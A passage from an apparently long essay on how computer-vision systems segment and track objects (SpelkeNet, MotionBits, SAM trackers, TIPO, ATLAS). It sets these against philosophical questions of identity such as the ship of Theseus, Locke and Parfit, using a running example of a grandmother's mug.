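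The criteria can also go wrong with ordinary objects. Suppose a shop sells mugs only in matching pairs, and a model learns from pictures of these pairs. One number, q, sets the colour of both mugs, while x₁ and x₂ set their positions. The left mug's pixels depend on q and x₁, and the right mug's pixels depend on q and x₂, so each mug's pixels have rank 2. All the pixels together depend on only three numbers. Since 2 + 2 is greater than 3, the two mugs are not independent, and if neither mug can be split by itself, the order-0 criterion counts the pair as a single object. A customer would count two objects, because one mug can break while the other stays intact.

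## Are objects the things that move on their own?

When a customer picks up one of the paired mugs, the other stays on the shelf, which the pictures of mugs in pairs never showed. Many researchers would therefore define an object as a bounded group of physical parts that moves together when something pushes it. They call such a group a Spelke object, after Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies how infants divide up what they see.

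### What infants expect of objects

Spelke proposed that infants expect objects to follow a few principles:

- Cohesion: an object stays in one piece as it moves, and separately from its neighbours.
- Continuity: it follows a connected path and does not vanish in one place and reappear in another.
- Solidity: it does not pass through other objects.
- Contact: it changes another object's motion only by touching it.

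In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, which hid the middle of the rod. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them, and these infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had taken the moving ends to be parts of one object. They showed no such preference if the rod had stayed still behind the block.

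*Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius et al., 2025) reviews the later evidence. Infants saw the two moving ends as one object just as readily when the parts differed in colour and texture. At three months, they saw two touching objects as separate if the objects moved relative to each other, but they often treated still ones as a single unit even when they looked different. Besides motion, infants used depth to separate still objects, and some studies found that they used proximity too. Adults also use similarity. Infants hardly seem to use it for this purpose at first, but models that cluster DINO's features depend heavily on it.

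### Pushing things to see what comes apart

A robot can create the motion it needs. In interactive perception, a robot acts on a scene to perceive it better. For example, it might push a pile of things to see which parts move together.

To use the results, the robot needs a test for moving together. Equal speed won't do, because the rim of a turning plate moves faster than its middle. Qian, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MotionBits*, compare twists instead. A twist describes the motion of a whole rigid body from a fixed viewpoint. On a flat surface it consists of a turning rate ω and a velocity (a, b), and the point of the body at (x, y) moves with velocity

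(a − ωy, b + ωx)

If a plate turns about the origin at one radian per second, a point 5 cm from the centre moves at 5 cm per second and a point 12 cm from the centre moves at 12 cm per second. Both points have the same twist, ω = 1 and a = b = 0. Two points belong to the same MotionBit if their twists are equal throughout a stretch of video and nonzero for at least part of it.

In one demonstration, a robot handled objects made by gluing coloured blocks together. A standard segmentation model outlined the blocks separately, while the MotionBits method grouped each glued object as one. Grouping by motion can also split what a standard model outlines as a single object, such as a keyboard, whose keys move separately when someone presses them. On 349 videos of robots and people handling things, MotionBits beat earlier methods by 37.3% in average overlap with hand-labelled masks.

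Anything that stays still throughout the video counts as background. If the robot pushes the grandmother's mug and leaves the copy alone, it finds only one mug. It could push everything on the counter in turn, but it might break a mug that someone wants to keep intact.

### Virtual pokes

SpelkeNet simulates pushes from a single photograph. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built it on an idea from earlier counterfactual world models, which predict how a scene would look if one patch had moved. Those models gave only one prediction per push. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it, and a model limited to one prediction blurs the two outcomes together.

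SpelkeNet instead learns a probability for each possible movement. The seven-billion-parameter network trained on about 7,000 hours of video to predict optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each patch of an image moves between two frames. The researchers also specify that the camera is still. Otherwise, the network might respond to a poke by predicting motion across the whole image, as if the camera had moved.

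The program first makes a map of movable places. For each patch i, it adds up the probabilities of all movements v longer than some threshold τ:

p(i) = Σ P(v at i), over all v with ‖v‖ > τ

A cup should score high on this map and a wall low. The program picks a high-scoring point and applies a virtual poke by adding to the network's input that this point has moved in a certain direction. The network then predicts how the other patches move. It can do this one patch at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so that an arm and its hand move compatibly.

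In the main tests, the program poked each point in eight directions and generated three possible outcomes for each direction. If f⁽ʳ⁾ is the rth of R pokes and d⁽ʳ⁾(u) is the average displacement the network predicts at patch u, the score of that patch is

s(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ f⁽ʳ⁾ · d⁽ʳ⁾(u)

Finally, a standard technique called Otsu's method chooses the cut-off that best divides the scores into high and low groups. The patches in the high group form the segment.

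Suppose the program pokes the grandmother's mug right, left, up and down by one unit. The handle moves 0.9 units in the same direction as each poke, so it scores 0.9. The woman's hand, elsewhere in the picture, drifts 0.5 units to the right every time. It scores (0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, so the program excludes it. SpelkeNet does predict stray movements like this, but they usually vary between pokes.

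Averaging works less well if two things regularly move together in the training videos. A poke specifies only that one patch has moved, and the network fills in what usually moves with it. In ordinary videos, a moving mug is often in someone's hand, so if the woman's hand is close to the mug, the network may predict that the hand follows the mug in every direction. The segment would then include both.

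### How well it matches human judgment

Venkatesh and colleagues tested SpelkeNet on SpelkeBench, their own set of 500 images. They started with images in which annotators had outlined every entity, and removed the regions labelled as stuff, such as sky and ground. They then removed by hand the things that do not normally move, including kitchen sinks and traffic signs, and chose varied scenes that contained only suitable objects. They also annotated about 50 images from robot videos. The benchmark's correct answers are people's judgments about what would move together, which were not tested by pushing the objects.

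The table gives results with and without a point marked on the object. Recall is the proportion of annotated objects that the model found, averaged over looser and stricter standards for a match. Precision is the proportion of the model's segments that matched an annotated object.

| Model | Recall, with point | Overlap, with point | Precision, no point | Recall, no point | Overlap, no point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
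| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| SAM 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual world model | 0.33 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| DINOv2, large | 0.25 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

When given a point on an object, SpelkeNet did best. SAM 2 often outlined a logo or a patch of skin instead of the thing it belonged to, and DINO merged objects of the same kind. Without a point, SAM 2 found more of the objects and outlined them more accurately, but only about one in nine of its segments matched an object, compared with about one in three of SpelkeNet's. A machine that had to look after everything on the counter would have to find objects without a point, since nobody would be there to click on each mug.

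*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from the same group that reaches the same two scores when given a point. The paper also tests an adaptive form of Slot Attention, which had an overlap of only 0.25. The new model can predict how a scene will look and move after a poke, and it can find parts that move separately, such as a laptop lid. On a benchmark of such parts, its overlap was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best earlier method tested.

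The 2026 model also estimates which objects move which others. For objects i and j, it computes

wᵢⱼ = P(j moves | i moves)

These probabilities can differ by direction. Moving a plate usually moves the potato on it, so that probability might be 0.9, while the probability that moving the potato disturbs the plate might be only 0.1. The program can average an object's effects on all the others to choose what to remove first from a stack without disturbing the rest.

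### Learning from a child's view

Psychologists disagree about how much of infants' knowledge of objects is learned, and Spelke has argued that people have many innate mental abilities. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, asked how much a network could learn from what children see. They trained one on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 children. The network learned to predict the rest of a frame from a tenth of its patches and a full frame from a fraction of a second earlier.

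To find an object, the researchers shift one patch of it, let the network predict the resulting scene, and keep the pixels that moved. They repeat this in eight directions. The largest network trained on the children's videos scored an overlap of 0.50 on a version of SpelkeBench with 547 images. SAM 2 scored 0.62, and a segmentation model trained on COCO's labelled photographs scored 0.51. Networks trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as those trained on all the children's videos. With 7,000 hours of more varied video, the score rose to 0.61.

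Grouping patches by the similarity of their DINOv3 features scored 0.48 at the same image resolution and 0.57 at a higher one, so simulated motion is not clearly better than similarity on this benchmark. But simulated motion did better with a smaller child-trained network, whose score fell from 0.50 to 0.42 when Aw and colleagues grouped its patches by similarity instead.

The network learned how scenes change, but the researchers supplied the procedure of shifting a patch and treating whatever moves with it as an object. They suggest that evolution might supply something similar in people. The result shows that a learner given this definition of an object can apply it after a few months' worth of experience, but not that a learner would arrive at the definition by itself.

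Object segmentation also took longer to develop in the network than the other abilities Aw and colleagues tested. It needed about 70% of the training to make most of its gains, compared with 5% for judging depth. They warn against reading much into this order, because the tests differ in difficulty and matched tests for children don't yet exist.

### When the observer moves instead

Things that never move can still shift in the image when the camera moves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, with 7,163 hours of driving and web video. Their program computes the optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each pixel shifts between frames. It joins neighbouring pixels whose flow differs by no more than 1.5 pixels and treats each group as a provisional object. An image network then learns to give similar features to pixels in the same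 group and different features to pixels in different groups.

If a camera moves sideways by a distance t, a still point at depth D shifts in the image by about

shift = F·t / D

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000 and a movement of 10 cm, a gravestone 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and a hedge 10 metres away by 10. The difference is well above 1.5, so the program finds the edge between them. But where the stone meets the grass, both are at the same depth and shift equally. Unless something else separates them, the stone and the ground in front of it form one group.

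Li and colleagues accept that motion boundaries match object boundaries only roughly. They judged their network by how well its features helped with tasks such as estimating depth and planning a car's route, and did not score the masks. A moving observer can get some of the outline of a house or a tree from motion boundaries, much as infants separate still objects at different depths. But the observer learns where the depth changes, which can happen at a fold in a curtain as well as at the edge of an object.

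### What actions add to the theorems

Actions also help a learner describe the contents of a slot. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, study pairs of images taken before and after one property of one object changes. They build on a theorem about a scene with d latent variables in total. If a learner sees changes in d independent directions, each affecting a single variable, it can recover every variable up to reordering, a change of units and a shift of the zero point.

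Like the first theorem about slots, this one does not account for interchangeable objects. Mansouri and colleagues therefore separate the objects first and use the same encoder for each. Two mugs with three properties each have six latent variables in total, but a change in the colour of one mug also trains the encoder to represent the colour of the other, so three kinds of change are enough instead of six. With k objects, the learner needs k times fewer kinds of change.

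The learner also has to work out which object changed. If δ is the change, ẑᵢ the content of slot i before it, and ẑ′ⱼ the content of slot j after it, training reduces the smallest mismatch over all pairs of slots:

min over i, j of ‖ẑ′ⱼ − (ẑᵢ + δ)‖²

If two slots hold the positions 2 and 7 before a shift of 1, and 8 and 2 afterwards, only the change from 7 to 8 matches the shift. This is enough to identify the object at 7 as the one that moved, even though it is now in a different slot.

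In tests with two to four flat shapes and five properties, the learned values correlated with the true ones at 0.93 to 0.95 on average. An ordinary image network trained on the same kind of changes scored between 0.27 and 0.58. The scenes had plain backgrounds and few objects.

This would limit how the model could recode the mug's distance from the edge of the counter. The model could store the distance in inches, or measure it from another point, but it could no longer store e^(−x/10). It might still reverse the direction, so someone would have to check whether the stored numbers rise or fall as the mug moves away from the edge.

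However, the actions do not determine which things are objects. Mansouri and colleagues assume that each object occupies its own set of pixels, and rely on theorems by Brady and colleagues and by Lachapelle and colleagues to divide the image into objects. Outside a simulator, actions also rarely change only one property. For example, someone who pushes a mug usually turns it a little.

### Plates, hands, houses and graves

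Suppose we define objects by how they respond to a set of actions A. Two parts belong to the same object if every action in A either moves them together or leaves both still. Adding an action to A can split an object but never join two, because parts that one action separates stay separate. All the parts that no action in A can move form a single background.

In the earlier example of two trays with a cup and a saucer on each, a robot that can only push trays finds two objects. If it can also lift cups, it finds four. With a hammer, it would find many more within each cup. There is therefore no point in dividing the scene by every possible action, and someone has to choose which actions count.

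When SpelkeNet pokes the bottom object in a stack, the segment includes everything that object supports, so poking a plate also selects the food on it. Venkatesh and colleagues say that a robot clearing a table should treat a plate and its contents as one unit but a napkin on the plate as a separate object. That distinction comes from what people do at dinner, since the napkin would move with the plate too, and a fork can lift a potato as easily as a hand can lift a napkin. The 2026 model can record that the plate moves the potato and not the reverse, which is more useful than treating them as one object or as two unrelated ones.

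With a hand, the answer can depend on how often the network predicts each outcome. Suppose the woman's hand fills 5% of the picture and the rest of her body 35%, and the program pokes the hand. If her body comes along fully in a quarter of the predicted outcomes, the hand scores 1, the body 0.25 and the background 0, and Otsu's method selects only the hand. If her body comes along in half of the outcomes, the method selects the whole woman. The proportion depends on the training videos, so a network trained mostly on videos of people washing up might give a different answer from one trained mostly on videos of people walking.

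Whether a house counts as a Spelke object depends on the strength of the action. A robot arm can't move a house, but people occasionally jack one up and carry it away on a lorry, so the house is a Spelke object for the haulage firm and part of the background for the robot. Similarly, Rutar and colleagues describe how a cup that a person can drink from may be a refuge for a spider. The spider can't move the cup, so its pushes would never separate the cup from the counter. SpelkeNet is also likely to miss the house because it pokes only places that seem likely to move, and houses in videos hardly ever do. SpelkeBench would not reveal this failure, because its designers removed fixed things.

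Which part of an old tree moves as a unit depends on the kind of action as well as its strength. A hand bends a twig but doesn't move the trunk. A tree-transplanting machine lifts the trunk, but it also takes a ball of soil and cuts off the outer roots, so the unit that moves is not quite the tree. A chainsaw lets most of the tree move as a whole, but it destroys the tree that someone loved.

Spelke objects hold together and move as a whole when pushed, so the definition excludes graves and valued stuff such as water. A headstone and a coffin are each Spelke objects, since someone can move them with enough force. But if a family moves both to another cemetery, they make a new grave and leave an empty plot behind, because the old grave was partly a place, which can't be moved. A machine that listed only movable things before clearing the ground could carry the headstone and flowers to safety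 and still destroy the grave.

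## Does a tracker's "same object" match what makes a thing the same?

A headstone that a family moves to another cemetery is still the same headstone. To look after it, a machine has to recognise it wherever it is. The usual tool for this is a tracker, a program that outlines an object in every frame of a video and gives all the outlines one identity number. Every tracker therefore applies some rule about when an object is the same as an earlier one, and that rule may differ from the one that matters to the object's owner.

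### Memory and overlap

*SAM 2* (2024) extended the Segment Anything Model to video by giving it a memory. A user marks an object in one frame, and the model follows it through the rest. According to *SAM 2++* (2025), the model combines each frame's features with the mask it predicted for that frame and stores the result in a memory bank, where new entries replace the oldest. Before it outlines the object in the next frame, it adjusts that frame's features by comparing them with the stored ones. The bank also holds the frames the user marked and short summaries of the object, according to *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* (2024).

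*SAM 3* (2025) adds a detector that finds every object matching a phrase or an example image and gives each one its own identity. The detector runs alongside a tracker with a memory. When a newly detected mask overlaps enough with a mask the tracker is already following, the object keeps its old identity.

This rule treats an object as the same as an earlier one if it looks similar and appears about where the tracker predicted. It works for most of what happens in a kitchen because things rarely change much from one frame to the next.

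### Slots that follow an object

Slot-based models have to follow objects that nobody has marked. SAVi (2021), a version of Slot Attention for video, carries each slot from one frame to the next. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why slots in such models still swap objects.

One cause is that the same vector has to change with the object's appearance to reconstruct the frame, but stay constant to keep track of the object. The other cause is the weighted mean in Slot Attention, which divides a slot's share of each patch by its total share of all the patches. Suppose the woman's hand covers her grandmother's mug, so that in each of ten patches the hand's slot has a share of 0.95 and the mug's slot has 0.05. After the division, both slots give every patch a weight of 0.1, so the mug's slot fills up with information about the hand.

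Tran and colleagues multiply each weight by the square root of the original share. The hand's slot now gives each patch a weight of 0.1 × √0.95, or about 0.097, and the mug's slot gives it 0.1 × √0.05, or about 0.022. The hidden mug's slot therefore takes in much less of the hand.

They also give each slot two vectors. A local state describes how the object looks in the current frame, and an identity state, e, is meant to hold what stays the same. One of the terms that train the identity state comes from an earlier model, Slot Contrast. For slot k at time t, it is

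−log [ exp(cos(eₜᵏ, eₜ₊₁ᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(eₜᵏ, eₜ₊₁ʲ)/τ) ]

where cos measures how similar two vectors are and τ sets how sharply the comparison favours the best match. The sum runs over the slots of all the videos the model is processing together. The term is small when a slot's identity state resembles its own next state more than any other slot's.

On real YouTube videos, this model scored 55.0 on an adjusted Rand index computed over whole videos, which falls when slots swap objects. The best earlier model scored 46.0. In one video, a bear disappeared behind a waterfall and had the same slot as before when it came out.

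However, the "identity" in this model is a slowly changing summary of how an object looks. The training term rewards slot 3 for continuing to resemble itself, whether or not it still follows the same object. Tran and colleagues say that tracking objects through long periods out of sight remains an open problem, and that the pretrained features they use may not distinguish objects that look alike.

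### Leaving the picture and coming back

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, tested whether small networks keep information about hidden objects. The networks saw eight steps of a scene and predicted the next eight. When one object passed behind another, signals associated with hidden objects became stronger. Suppressing these signals changed the predictions, but control tests gave mixed evidence on whether these signals in particular were responsible. The networks received a list of the objects, so they never had to work out which object had come back.

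When a camera moves through a building, a tracker must decide whether each object that comes into view is new or one it has already seen. Su and colleagues tested trackers on 142 videos of indoor scenes, using up to 1,500 frames of each. In one video, the camera leaves a seating area, passes a vending machine and returns. One tracker gave the same identity to several sofas, the vending machine and part of a corridor. Another gave the seats new identities when the camera came back. Su and colleagues' own system, Savvy, kept the seats' identities. It compares a returning object with a stored record of its appearance before giving it its old identity.

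Savvy scored 18.4 out of 100 over whole sequences, and its best rival scored 11.5. Part of the shortfall arose because Savvy and the annotators divided rooms at different levels of detail, but Savvy still scored only 28.6 when it received credit for sensible parts.

Scores for single frames can hide such errors completely. Su and colleagues give the example of a tracker that outlines an object perfectly in four frames but changes its identity number in the last one. Each frame would get a perfect score on its own. Their score for the whole sequence counts only the longest stretch with the same identity number, which is 3/4 of the object's appearances, and treats the extra identity as half an error, giving (3/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 1/2.

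### Taking apart a moka pot

*Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes someone preparing a moka pot, a stovetop coffee maker. The person unscrews the top, pulls out the funnel-shaped filter, and later puts the pot back together. SAM 2.1, an updated version of SAM 2, still tracked the pot as a single object after it came apart, and then lost some of the pieces.

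In *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) noticed that when an apple turns into a pile of white pieces, trackers usually lose part of it and seldom follow the wrong thing. They built TubeletGraph to recover the missing parts. It tracks every region of the video and starts a new track for any region that existing tracks don't cover. The new region counts as a continuation of the original object if more than 30% of it lies inside one of SAM 2's candidate masks for the object and its CLIP features are similar enough to the object's. Sun and colleagues justify the similarity requirement by saying that a chrysalis can become a butterfly but not a bird.

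A language model then describes what happened. Of 108 changes that people had annotated, TubeletGraph detected 20.4% at the right time and got 6.5% completely right, including the resulting pieces and the descriptions.

TubeletGraph can't detect assembly, but two systems from 2026 can. Gardenal and colleagues built one of them, TIPO, which starts from the shape of the tracked mask. If the pot's mask is in two pieces, the pot may have come apart, or a hand may be in front of it. TIPO picks random points on each piece and asks SAM to outline the object at each point. It then scores every way of grouping the pieces into objects. A grouping's score is the product, over its groups, of

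inner × (1 − outer)

The inner term is the average fraction of the group covered by the outlines from its pieces, and the outer term is the fraction of the other pieces that those outlines cover.

If a hand hides the middle of a pen, an outline that starts from either visible end covers both ends. If TIPO groups the ends as one object, the inner term is 1 and the outer term is 0, so the score is 1. Treating them as two objects scores 0, because each outline also covers the other piece completely. With an unscrewed pot, each outline stays on its own piece. Treating the pieces as two objects scores 1, while treating them as one scores 0.5, because an outline covers half of the group on average. A multimodal language model compares the current frame with earlier ones and accepts or rejects the best proposal. TIPO detects assembly similarly, by checking whether outlines that start from two tracked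 objects cover each other.

To test such systems, Gardenal and colleagues created VISTA, a set of 50 videos of household objects, flat-pack furniture and toy vehicles being taken apart or put together. The videos show 124 assemblies and 132 disassemblies. A system gets credit for a change only if it finds the right number of objects before and after, places the change correctly between its neighbours in the sequence, and outlines every object involved with an overlap above one half.

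The first score in the next table is the average overlap between predicted and correct masks, with all the objects in a frame pooled together. The other two scores each combine precision and recall, one for the changes in each video and the other for the separate objects in its last frame.

| Tracker | Added system | Pooled overlap | Changes | Objects in last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | none | 83.1 | – | 40.6 |
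| SAM 2.1 | TubeletGraph | 88.1 | 12.5 | 44.3 |
| SAM 2.1 | TIPO | 90.7 | 44.7 | 70.1 |
| SAM 3 | none | 87.9 | – | 38.2 |
| SAM 3 | TubeletGraph | 89.4 | 3.3 | 40.4 |
| SAM 3 | TIPO | 91.4 | 42.5 | 70.5 |

SAM 3 alone finds most of the right pixels but is much worse at identifying the objects that exist at the end. TubeletGraph gets worse when it uses the better tracker, because it looks for a change only after the tracker has lost something. Part of TubeletGraph's low score comes from assemblies, but TIPO also scores higher on disassemblies alone, 39.8 to 25.6 with SAM 2.1. TIPO still misses many small parts, such as screws and toy wheels.

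Lam, Sun and Hariharan (2026), in *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition*, detect assembly by playing the video backwards, so that a memory card going into a camera looks like one coming out. Their system, ATLAS, tracks everything in both directions without needing a marked object. Following Spelke's principle of cohesion, they count an object as coming apart when its points stop forming a connected surface, and objects as combining when their points start to move together. On 97 short videos with 144 assemblies and 158 decompositions, ATLAS got 36.1% of the changes completely right, compared with 16.2% for TubeletGraph run separately in each direction.

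### The ship and the statue

These systems disagree about which object is which after a change, as philosophers have for centuries. According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted. Thomas Hobbes added a collector who keeps the old planks and builds a ship from them in the original order. The repaired ship has the better claim to be the original if an artifact survives gradual repair, and the rebuilt ship does if an artifact's identity depends on its material. They can't both be the original, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two separate ships.

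The table below compares the rules each system follows.

| System | A part comes off | Parts go together |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 and SAM 3 | One identity covers both pieces, or a piece drops out | Both identities may continue |
| TubeletGraph | Nearby, similar pieces all continue the original | No rule |
| VISTA and TIPO | The whole ends and every piece is new | The parts end and the whole is new |
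| ATLAS | One piece continues the whole and the other is new | One part continues as the whole and the other ends |

Suppose the ship has ten planks and the Athenians replace them one at a time. Under VISTA's rule, every removal and every insertion creates a new ship, so there have been 21 ships by the end, counting the first. Gardenal and colleagues built a rival system around a language model, and they tell it to start a new track for each resulting object, "even one that looks almost unchanged". The reassembled moka pot is a new object too. John Locke would have agreed, since he held that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. The pot's owner would probably say she has had the same coffee maker all along.

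ATLAS would keep one identity for the repaired ship throughout, which is closer to how most people talk about repairs. But the ship that Hobbes's collector builds would inherit the identity of one of its planks. ATLAS also counts putting sunglasses into a case as an assembly, so it ends the track for the sunglasses even though they are unharmed. If the woman put her grandmother's mug in a box, a machine with this rule would stop listing the mug as an object.

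TubeletGraph might count both the repaired hull and a nearby pile of old planks as the ship. It can do this without contradiction because it traces what came from the original and doesn't require a single successor. This is useful to a cook who wants to know where all the apple went, but less useful to a museum that has to decide which ship to display.

The benchmarks also build in these choices. In some examples from M³-VOS, another set of videos, the annotators keep outlining a puzzle piece after someone has fitted it into the puzzle. Lam and colleagues excluded 20 of its videos because their rule treats assembly differently.

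A second old puzzle concerns a clay statue that someone squashes. The statue is gone, but the clay is still there. Some philosophers conclude that two objects had been in the same place, and others that there was one object under two descriptions. ATLAS cannot represent two objects in the same place for long, because it ends one of any two established tracks whose masks overlap by more than 90%. It also detects only splits and mergers, so it would not detect the squashing as a change. As long as it kept up with the changing shape, it would follow the clay, even if the sculptor cared about the statue.

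A program could apply each owner's own rule by using a graph like the one in VISTA's correct answers, which links the objects before each change to the objects after it. The links lead from the first moka pot to its parts and then to the reassembled pot. One owner might count a pot as the same if its boiler and top both come from the old one, while a collector of antique coffee makers might insist on the original filter too. The graph would have to be much more accurate than today's systems can make it, and owners would still have to supply their rules.

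### Why people care which one it is

Experiments with duplicated possessions suggest that many owners judge whether an object is the same by its history. Hood and Bloom (2008) found that children were reluctant to accept copies of objects they were attached to. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference when the original was valuable for another reason.

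In five experiments, Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and Authenticity*, had adults read stories in which someone duplicated an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. People valued an original artwork above a perfect duplicate mainly because they saw the original as the product of a unique creative act and because the artist had been in physical contact with it. The stories were hypothetical, so the results show how people judge such cases, not what they would pay at an auction.

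Both reasons apply to the grandmother's mug, because she shaped it by hand. Neither has to leave a visible trace, so a tracker that compares appearances could miss both.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people are right to value things in this way. He held that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. Someone who values a painting values that particular painting, and not just the amount of beauty it adds to the world. Cohen distinguished this from personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to one person. His example was an eraser that he had used for decades. It had worn down from a cube to something nearly round, and he would have hated to lose it even though he could easily have bought another.

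One objection is that this attachment is a bias towards what we already have, and that people should try to correct it. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement can justify replacing something we value. But the machine's task in the kitchen doesn't depend on whether his argument is right. The woman wants her grandmother's mug, and a machine that swapped it for the copy would have failed her even if her preference were a bias.

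### One gap in view

Suppose a tracker has labelled the two mugs correctly, and then someone stands in front of the camera for a minute. When the view clears, there is a mug on the left and a mug on the right, as before. Let S be the possibility that the mugs changed places and N the possibility that they did not. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(frames | S) / P(frames | N)] × [P(S) / P(N)]

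The mugs look identical, so the new frames are equally likely either way. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and the frames don't change the odds. A tracker that keeps the old labels relies on the assumption that people usually put things back where they found them.

That assumption is often reasonable, but the errors add up. If the mugs change places unnoticed in a proportion p of gaps, independently each time, the chance that the labels are right after n gaps is

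(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

With p = 0.01, the chance is 68% after 50 gaps and 57% after 100, which is little better than tossing a coin.

Some evidence suggests that trackers seldom make this mistake. Gardenal and colleagues counted how often TIPO exchanged the identities of two tracked objects in VISTA, and found no cases. They expect such swaps to be rare with trackers like SAM 2.1 and SAM 3, which keep a separate memory for each object. But they made VISTA to study assembly and did not set out to hide look-alike objects from the camera. The annotators also labelled the objects by watching the same videos so, like the tracker, they could not have known if two identical objects had changed places out of view.

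### Could records supply the history?

An engineer could reply that a machine could get any information about an object's history. A second camera could record what the first one misses. The woman could put a tag under her grandmother's mug, or tell the machine whenever she moves it. A close-up photograph might reveal a scratch that the copy lacks. Museums already rely on records of past owners to establish that a painting is the original, because looking at it is not always enough.

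This reply is largely right. In the equation above, any evidence that is more likely under one possibility than the other shifts the odds. If a second camera correctly reports whether the mugs have changed places 99 times out of 100, its report that they stayed put multiplies the odds of N to S by 99. The argument about the mugs doesn't require knowledge that only people can have.

But records have to go back far enough. No camera filmed the grandmother making the mug, so the machine has to rely on someone's report that she made it. A tag can come off one mug and end up on the other. Continuous observation also reduces the privacy of the people in the room, and Su and colleagues warn that systems for following objects over long periods could increase surveillance. Many families would rather risk an occasional mix-up than have a camera running in the kitchen all day.

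Even a complete record would leave open some questions about whether an object is still the same one. The handle of the grandmother's mug might break off, and a potter might replace it. Years later the body might crack, and the potter might make a new one to fit the replacement handle. A film of every moment would show which clay went where and who shaped it. The woman might still say that she lost her grandmother's mug when the body cracked, while her brother might say that they lost it when the first handle broke. Since both could accept everything the film shows, their disagreement would be only about what they had valued in the mug.

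## Can a person be found as an object?

The woman at the counter matters more than either mug, so a machine that looks after her kitchen needs to find her too. Given the word "person", SAM 3 would outline her, including her clothes. But the outline could stand for a body (a physical thing that takes up space and whose parts move together), an organism (a living system that keeps itself going) or a subject (a being with experiences, memories and wishes).

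A human body usually comes with one brain and one subject, because a subject's mental life depends on a brain, and the brain depends on the rest of the body to keep it alive. In that case, a machine that finds the body has also found the brain and the subject. Much of what people want for one another, such as freedom from pain, concerns the subject, which a camera can't see directly.

### When body, organism and subject come apart

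Suppose the woman is pregnant. Her outline shows one body, but the number of organisms is disputed. In *Were You a Part of Your Mother?*, Elselijn Kingma distinguishes the containment view, on which the fetus is merely inside the pregnant organism, from the parthood view, on which it is part of that organism. Kingma argues that people generally assume containment without good reason.

In *Lady Parts* (2018), Kingma argues that the fetus is part of the mother because the placenta and cord join them, so no complete surface separates them until birth. If so, either mammalian organisms begin at birth or one organism can be part of another. Counting cells would not give a clean boundary either, because cells pass between mother and fetus in both directions, as IAI's *Consciousness, the brain, and our chimeric selves* describes. In *Pregnant Individuals*, Kingma and Finn suggest that individuality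 is a matter of degree, and that a pregnant mammal is highly individual but less so than one that is not pregnant. *Surviving Birth in One Piece* (Wilde, 2026) rejects both the view that the fetus is a substance and the view that it is a process.

We can't tell from any of these answers whether there is a second subject. That depends on whether the fetus has experiences yet, and a part of an organism might in principle have experiences.

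Conjoined twins can be two subjects in what looks like one body. Abigail and Brittany Hensel, American twins born in 1990, have separate heads and share a torso, and each controls the arm and leg on her own side. A model that outlines connected regions would count them as one object, although they are two people. The number of subjects can also be hard to determine. The brains of the Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined, and each can reportedly sense some of what the other sees.

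A prosthetic leg raises a question about boundaries rather than number. It moves with its owner, so a test based on motion would include it in her body, along with her shoes. It isn't alive, so it isn't part of the organism the way her other leg is. But she walks with it, and she may feel that someone who grabs it has grabbed her.

In an irreversible coma, the organism can outlast the subject, because the patient's heart beats and her wounds heal but she will never have another experience. Doctors can be wrong about such cases. In 2006, a team led by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen asked a woman with a diagnosis of vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain scan resembled those of healthy volunteers. Better scans can reduce such mistakes, but they can't show whether a patient who has lost all mental life is still the person her family knew.

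### What makes someone the same person later?

John Locke imagined that the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler. Locke concluded that the result is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. For Locke, being the same person depends on consciousness of one's past, and being the same man depends on a continuing life.

Thomas Reid objected that memory fades. In his example, a general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered a beating he got as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. The patches of the serving dish raised the same problem, because neighbouring patches matched but the patches at the two ends did not.

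Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) repairs the account by defining psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connection. A person at one time is strongly connected to a person at another if they share at least half as many direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, as hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. The general is psychologically continuous with the boy because each day of his life is strongly connected to the next.

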